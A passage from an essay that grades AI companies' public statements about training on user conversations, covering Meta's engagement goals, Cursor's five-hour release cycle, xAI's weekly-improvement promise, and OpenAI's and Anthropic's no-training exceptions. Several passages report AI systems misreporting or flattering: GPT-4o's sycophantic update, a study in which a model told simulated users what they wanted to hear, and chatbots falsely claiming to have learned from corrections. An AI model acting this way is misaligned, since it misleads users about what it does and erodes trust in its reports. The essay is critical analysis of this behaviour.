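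Some of the improvements firms describe are to products other than the chatbot. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalize the posts and ads they see, and presented this as a way to improve their experience. This changes the user's feed and benefits advertisers as well as users, but the chatbot learns nothing from it. Meta promised to notify people several weeks in advance.

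The biggest gap is between Meta's public account of its aims and its research report on character chatbots. On the training-data page, Meta says it selects data to make its models accurate, relevant and safe, and describes the resulting features as "helpful, engaging and responsible". In the research report, Nie and colleagues define their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth". They also checked safety and how well characters followed instructions, but judged each public version mainly by how often and how much people chatted.

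"Engaging" does appear in the public list. Most readers would take it to mean "interesting" and wouldn't guess that Meta judged new versions by whether people came back more often. For the character chatbots, the public account is misleading by omission, because someone who uses one for companionship might behave differently if they knew this.

That grade doesn't automatically apply to Meta AI, the general assistant. Nie and colleagues contrast their social chatbots with such assistants, which are built mainly to be knowledgeable and helpful. Meta also published the engagement goal voluntarily and in detail. But the report is dated March 3, 2026, almost a year after the last version it covers, which was too late for the people whose chats Meta had used.

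Meta handles edits to its statements better than OpenAI does. When it edited *Privacy Matters* in November 2025, Meta added a note giving the date, time and reason for the edit, which was to clarify that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. Readers can see what changed without having saved an old copy.

### Claims about speed

Cursor's claim about its coding model, Composer, is much more precise. Jackson and colleagues write that their method lets them ship an improved Composer "behind Auto as often as every five hours". Auto is the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, so a programmer who selects another company's model gets no benefit. "As often as" means that five hours is the shortest interval between releases, not necessarily the usual one.

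Cursor answers most of the six questions, including what changes (the weights), whose data it uses (people on the current version) and how it measured the result (an A/B test). It also describes each step of the cycle, which is enough to support its claim that it can release a new version within five hours, although nobody outside the company has checked this. Cursor doesn't say in the post whether it leaves out any customers' sessions.

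The word "improved" is harder to justify, because the evidence doesn't show that every new version is better. A new version can pass Cursor's check for significant decline without being any better, and the A/B figures measure progress on Composer 1.5, not the gain from each five-hour round.

The five-hour pace may not last either. Jackson and colleagues expect coding tools to take on longer tasks and users to return only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, though more informative, because users would be judging finished work. Anyone who applies the figure to a later product should check that it still holds.

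xAI made a similar claim about Grok with far less detail. On February 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced a public test of Grok 4.20 and asked for critical feedback. According to KOCPC's *Grok 4.2 public beta version is online*, a Taiwanese technology site's report that reproduces the post, Musk wrote that the model was "able to learn rapidly" and promised "improvements every week with release notes".

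The first weekly update was therefore due by February 24, a week before the second test version came out. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists that version's changes: better instruction following, fewer plausible but incorrect answers, clearer mathematical notation, more precise use of image search, and more reliable display of multiple images. Users may well have complained about these problems, but LatestLY doesn't attribute any of the fixes to their feedback, and engineers could have made some of the fixes without retraining the model.

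The company's notes for developers don't help much in testing the statement. The *Release Notes* from SpaceXSI, a newer name for xAI, have no entry for February 2026. The only entry for Grok 4.20, dated March 10, announces that the model is available and doesn't mention learning from users. The notes cover the developer interface, so they could omit changes to the Grok app. Later in the year they list Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 at intervals of 35 and 40 days, which is closer to Meta's pace than to a weekly one.

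Musk's phrase "able to learn rapidly" is too vague to test because he didn't specify what learns or from what. The promise of weekly improvements with notes is unsupported, but showing that it was false would require a complete record of changes to the app, since xAI could have altered the test version without changing its version number. Even so, an improvement without notes would have broken part of the promise.

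Other people then made the claim stronger. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* describes "a model that improves weekly based on real usage patterns", but Musk's post had only asked for feedback and promised updates. A reader could easily infer that the model would train itself on its users. Anyone judging such a claim should find the original wording first.

In May 2026, xAI introduced saved instructions called skills with the words "Teach Grok something once and it remembers across every conversation", as reproduced in Releasebot's *xAI Updates & Release Notes*. Despite the word "teach", the sentence describes a form of memory, because only a stored skill changes, and the user can edit it. "Every conversation" is a strong claim, and xAI gives no success rate, but users can test it by saving a skill and trying it in several new chats. A few days earlier, xAI had promised to improve the "model and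 product" behind its coding tool based on feedback. That promise is much less informative, because a firm could improve the product without changing the model.

### Promises not to train

The meaning of a firm's promise not to use certain data depends mainly on the exceptions. OpenAI writes that it does not train on business customers' content "by default". A customer can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a page where developers try out models. A manager who tells staff that OpenAI never trains on the company's data makes an accurate promise misleading by leaving out this exception.

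OpenAI makes three promises to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It won't keep their messages or the model's answers after processing a request, its staff can't review the content, and it won't train on enterprise data unless the customer explicitly opts in. Each promise needs its own check, because a firm can store data without training on it, or let staff read data that it later deletes. OpenAI attached a footnote to the promise about staff, and customers should read it before relying on that promise.

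A firm's promise not to train on users' chats is difficult to verify, even when the firm lists every exception. A customer could put an invented fact into its business chats and later ask new models about it. If a model repeated the fact, that would be strong evidence of a broken promise, provided the fact hadn't leaked elsewhere. Failure to repeat it would show very little, because a model can be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it. Even when firms keep such promises, there will usually be no public evidence that they have. Business customers have to rely on contracts, audits, and regulators who can demand internal records.

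Consumers may get a simpler version of the promise. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" of the training setting and of whether it used their data "in this way". This is accurate for ordinary chats, but Anthropic may also train some models on conversations it has flagged for safety review, whatever the user has chosen. Anthropic may have meant "in this way" to exclude such uses, but few readers would guess that. Taken alone, the sentence is misleading by omission, and a short clause about flagged chats would fix it.

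### An update without an announcement

A firm can also mislead people by saying nothing. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. These admissions are credible because they reflect badly on the company. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them couldn't have known that OpenAI had retrained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They could just as reasonably have blamed ChatGPT's memory feature or how they had worded their questions.

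OpenAI's later report answers most of the six questions but gives no test results. It also doesn't state whether the ratings included any from people who had opted out of training, which OpenAI's current policy would allow.

The report contains two versions of OpenAI's promise to communicate better. In one, OpenAI commits to announcing updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", along with their known limitations. This can be tested by comparing the dates of new models with the release notes. In the other, OpenAI says it will "try to communicate" subtle changes that can "meaningfully change" how people use ChatGPT. This wording lets OpenAI decide which changes are meaningful, a judgment it had just gotten wrong. A firm can avoid this problem by announcing every change to the weights, however small it expects the effect to be.

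Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 is a better example. It gives the date of each change, names the component, and states the new default for each group of models. Readers can tell that the company restored a setting and didn't retrain anything. But the account also came only after weeks of complaints.

### Chatbots that promise to learn

Chatbots also generate statements about their own learning. When a user corrects the date of the inauguration, the chatbot may reply that it has learned from the mistake and won't repeat it. This reply is poor evidence of learning, because the model produces it without looking up what the firm will do with the conversation.

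The way firms train models probably explains these replies. A language model produces likely continuations of text, and people who are corrected often say thanks and promise to remember. Post-training can make such replies more common, since raters tend to like gracious responses. The model also has no information about whether the firm will select the chat for training. Its statements about its own product are based on its training text, which may describe an older version, and on whatever the firm puts in its input.

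| What a chatbot might write after a correction | When it is accurate | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll use the right date in this chat" | While the correction remains in the model's input | Usually supported |
| "I'll remember that next time" | If the system saves a note and brings it up later | Unsupported until the user can see the note |
| "Your feedback helps me improve" | Possibly, if the firm trains a later model on it | Too vague to test |
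| "I've learned this and won't get it wrong for anyone else" | Not while the weights stay fixed | False |

No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots make false promises of this kind. The closest evidence is the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to tell simulated users what they wanted to hear. A promise to learn could win users' approval in the same way.

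Researchers could run a simple, direct test by correcting a chatbot on a hundred facts, recording any promises in its replies, and then asking about the same facts in new chats with memory on and off. They would also need a control group of facts they never corrected, because some answers will be right by chance.

A firm can use the system prompt to steer these replies. In one of its published prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to let dissatisfied users know that they can press thumbs-down to send feedback to the company. That feedback can affect a later model, but the instruction omits the fact that a rating also lets Anthropic train on the whole conversation.

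Outsiders can't see all the relevant instructions. Willison reports that Claude described extra blocks of text in its input, including notes about memory, that are missing from the published core prompt. A model's description of its input is better evidence than its description of its future training, because the model has access to the input, though it can still get the details wrong.

The firm should be answerable for what its chatbot says about learning. It chose the training and the instructions, it knows how it uses conversations, and only it can correct the model. Holding companies to what their chatbots tell customers has some legal precedent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. That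 case concerned a refund, and a court might not treat a vague promise to learn the same way, especially if the user lost nothing by believing it.

### What firms can reasonably leave out

Firms have good reasons not to explain everything. Most people who open a help page want to find a setting, and a long account of reward models would get in their way. Firms can give a short answer and link to a longer one. OpenAI already does something similar in its page on how it develops its models and in a privacy document. In the privacy document, OpenAI (2025) outlines the stages of training and notes that the text reflects its views as of August 2025.

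Even a short statement should include any exception that affects what users do. OpenAI explains the exception for rated answers in only 20 words in its help center, so it could fit the explanation on its main website too.

A firm can answer the six questions without publishing trade secrets or anyone's conversations, and without helping manipulators. Saying that it trains on thumbs ratings tells an attacker little they couldn't guess from seeing the buttons. The firm can withhold how many ratings it accepts from one account and what score makes its filter reject a rating, since an attacker could use those details to stay just below the limits.

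Firms have another incentive to be vague that doesn't serve users. If a precise claim turns out to be false, a regulator can act on it, but a statement that data "may" help "improve" a product is almost impossible to disprove. Readers shouldn't give a firm credit for this kind of caution.

Measurement is the most expensive part, because the firm has to train a second version without user data. It can repeat only the post-training, which is far cheaper than building a new model from scratch. It should also treat examples it generates from users' chats as user data. OpenAI, for instance, writes that it may use "information and our models" to create synthetic training material, and "information" could include chats.

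The following disclosure, which uses invented figures for an invented chatbot, answers all six questions in about 100 words. It would deserve the grade "supported" if the firm also published how it ran the test.

> On March 3, we released a model that we trained partly on chats from personal accounts between October and January. Paid reviewers compared answers to 200,000 of these chats. We aimed to reduce factual errors, not to increase time spent chatting. In our tests, 6.1 percent of answers contained an error, compared with 7.0 percent for the same model trained without chats (margin of error on the difference: 0.3 points). Coding did not improve. We exclude business accounts. We also exclude people who opt out, except for chats that they rate or that we flag for safety. A correction you make today cannot change the shared model before its next release.
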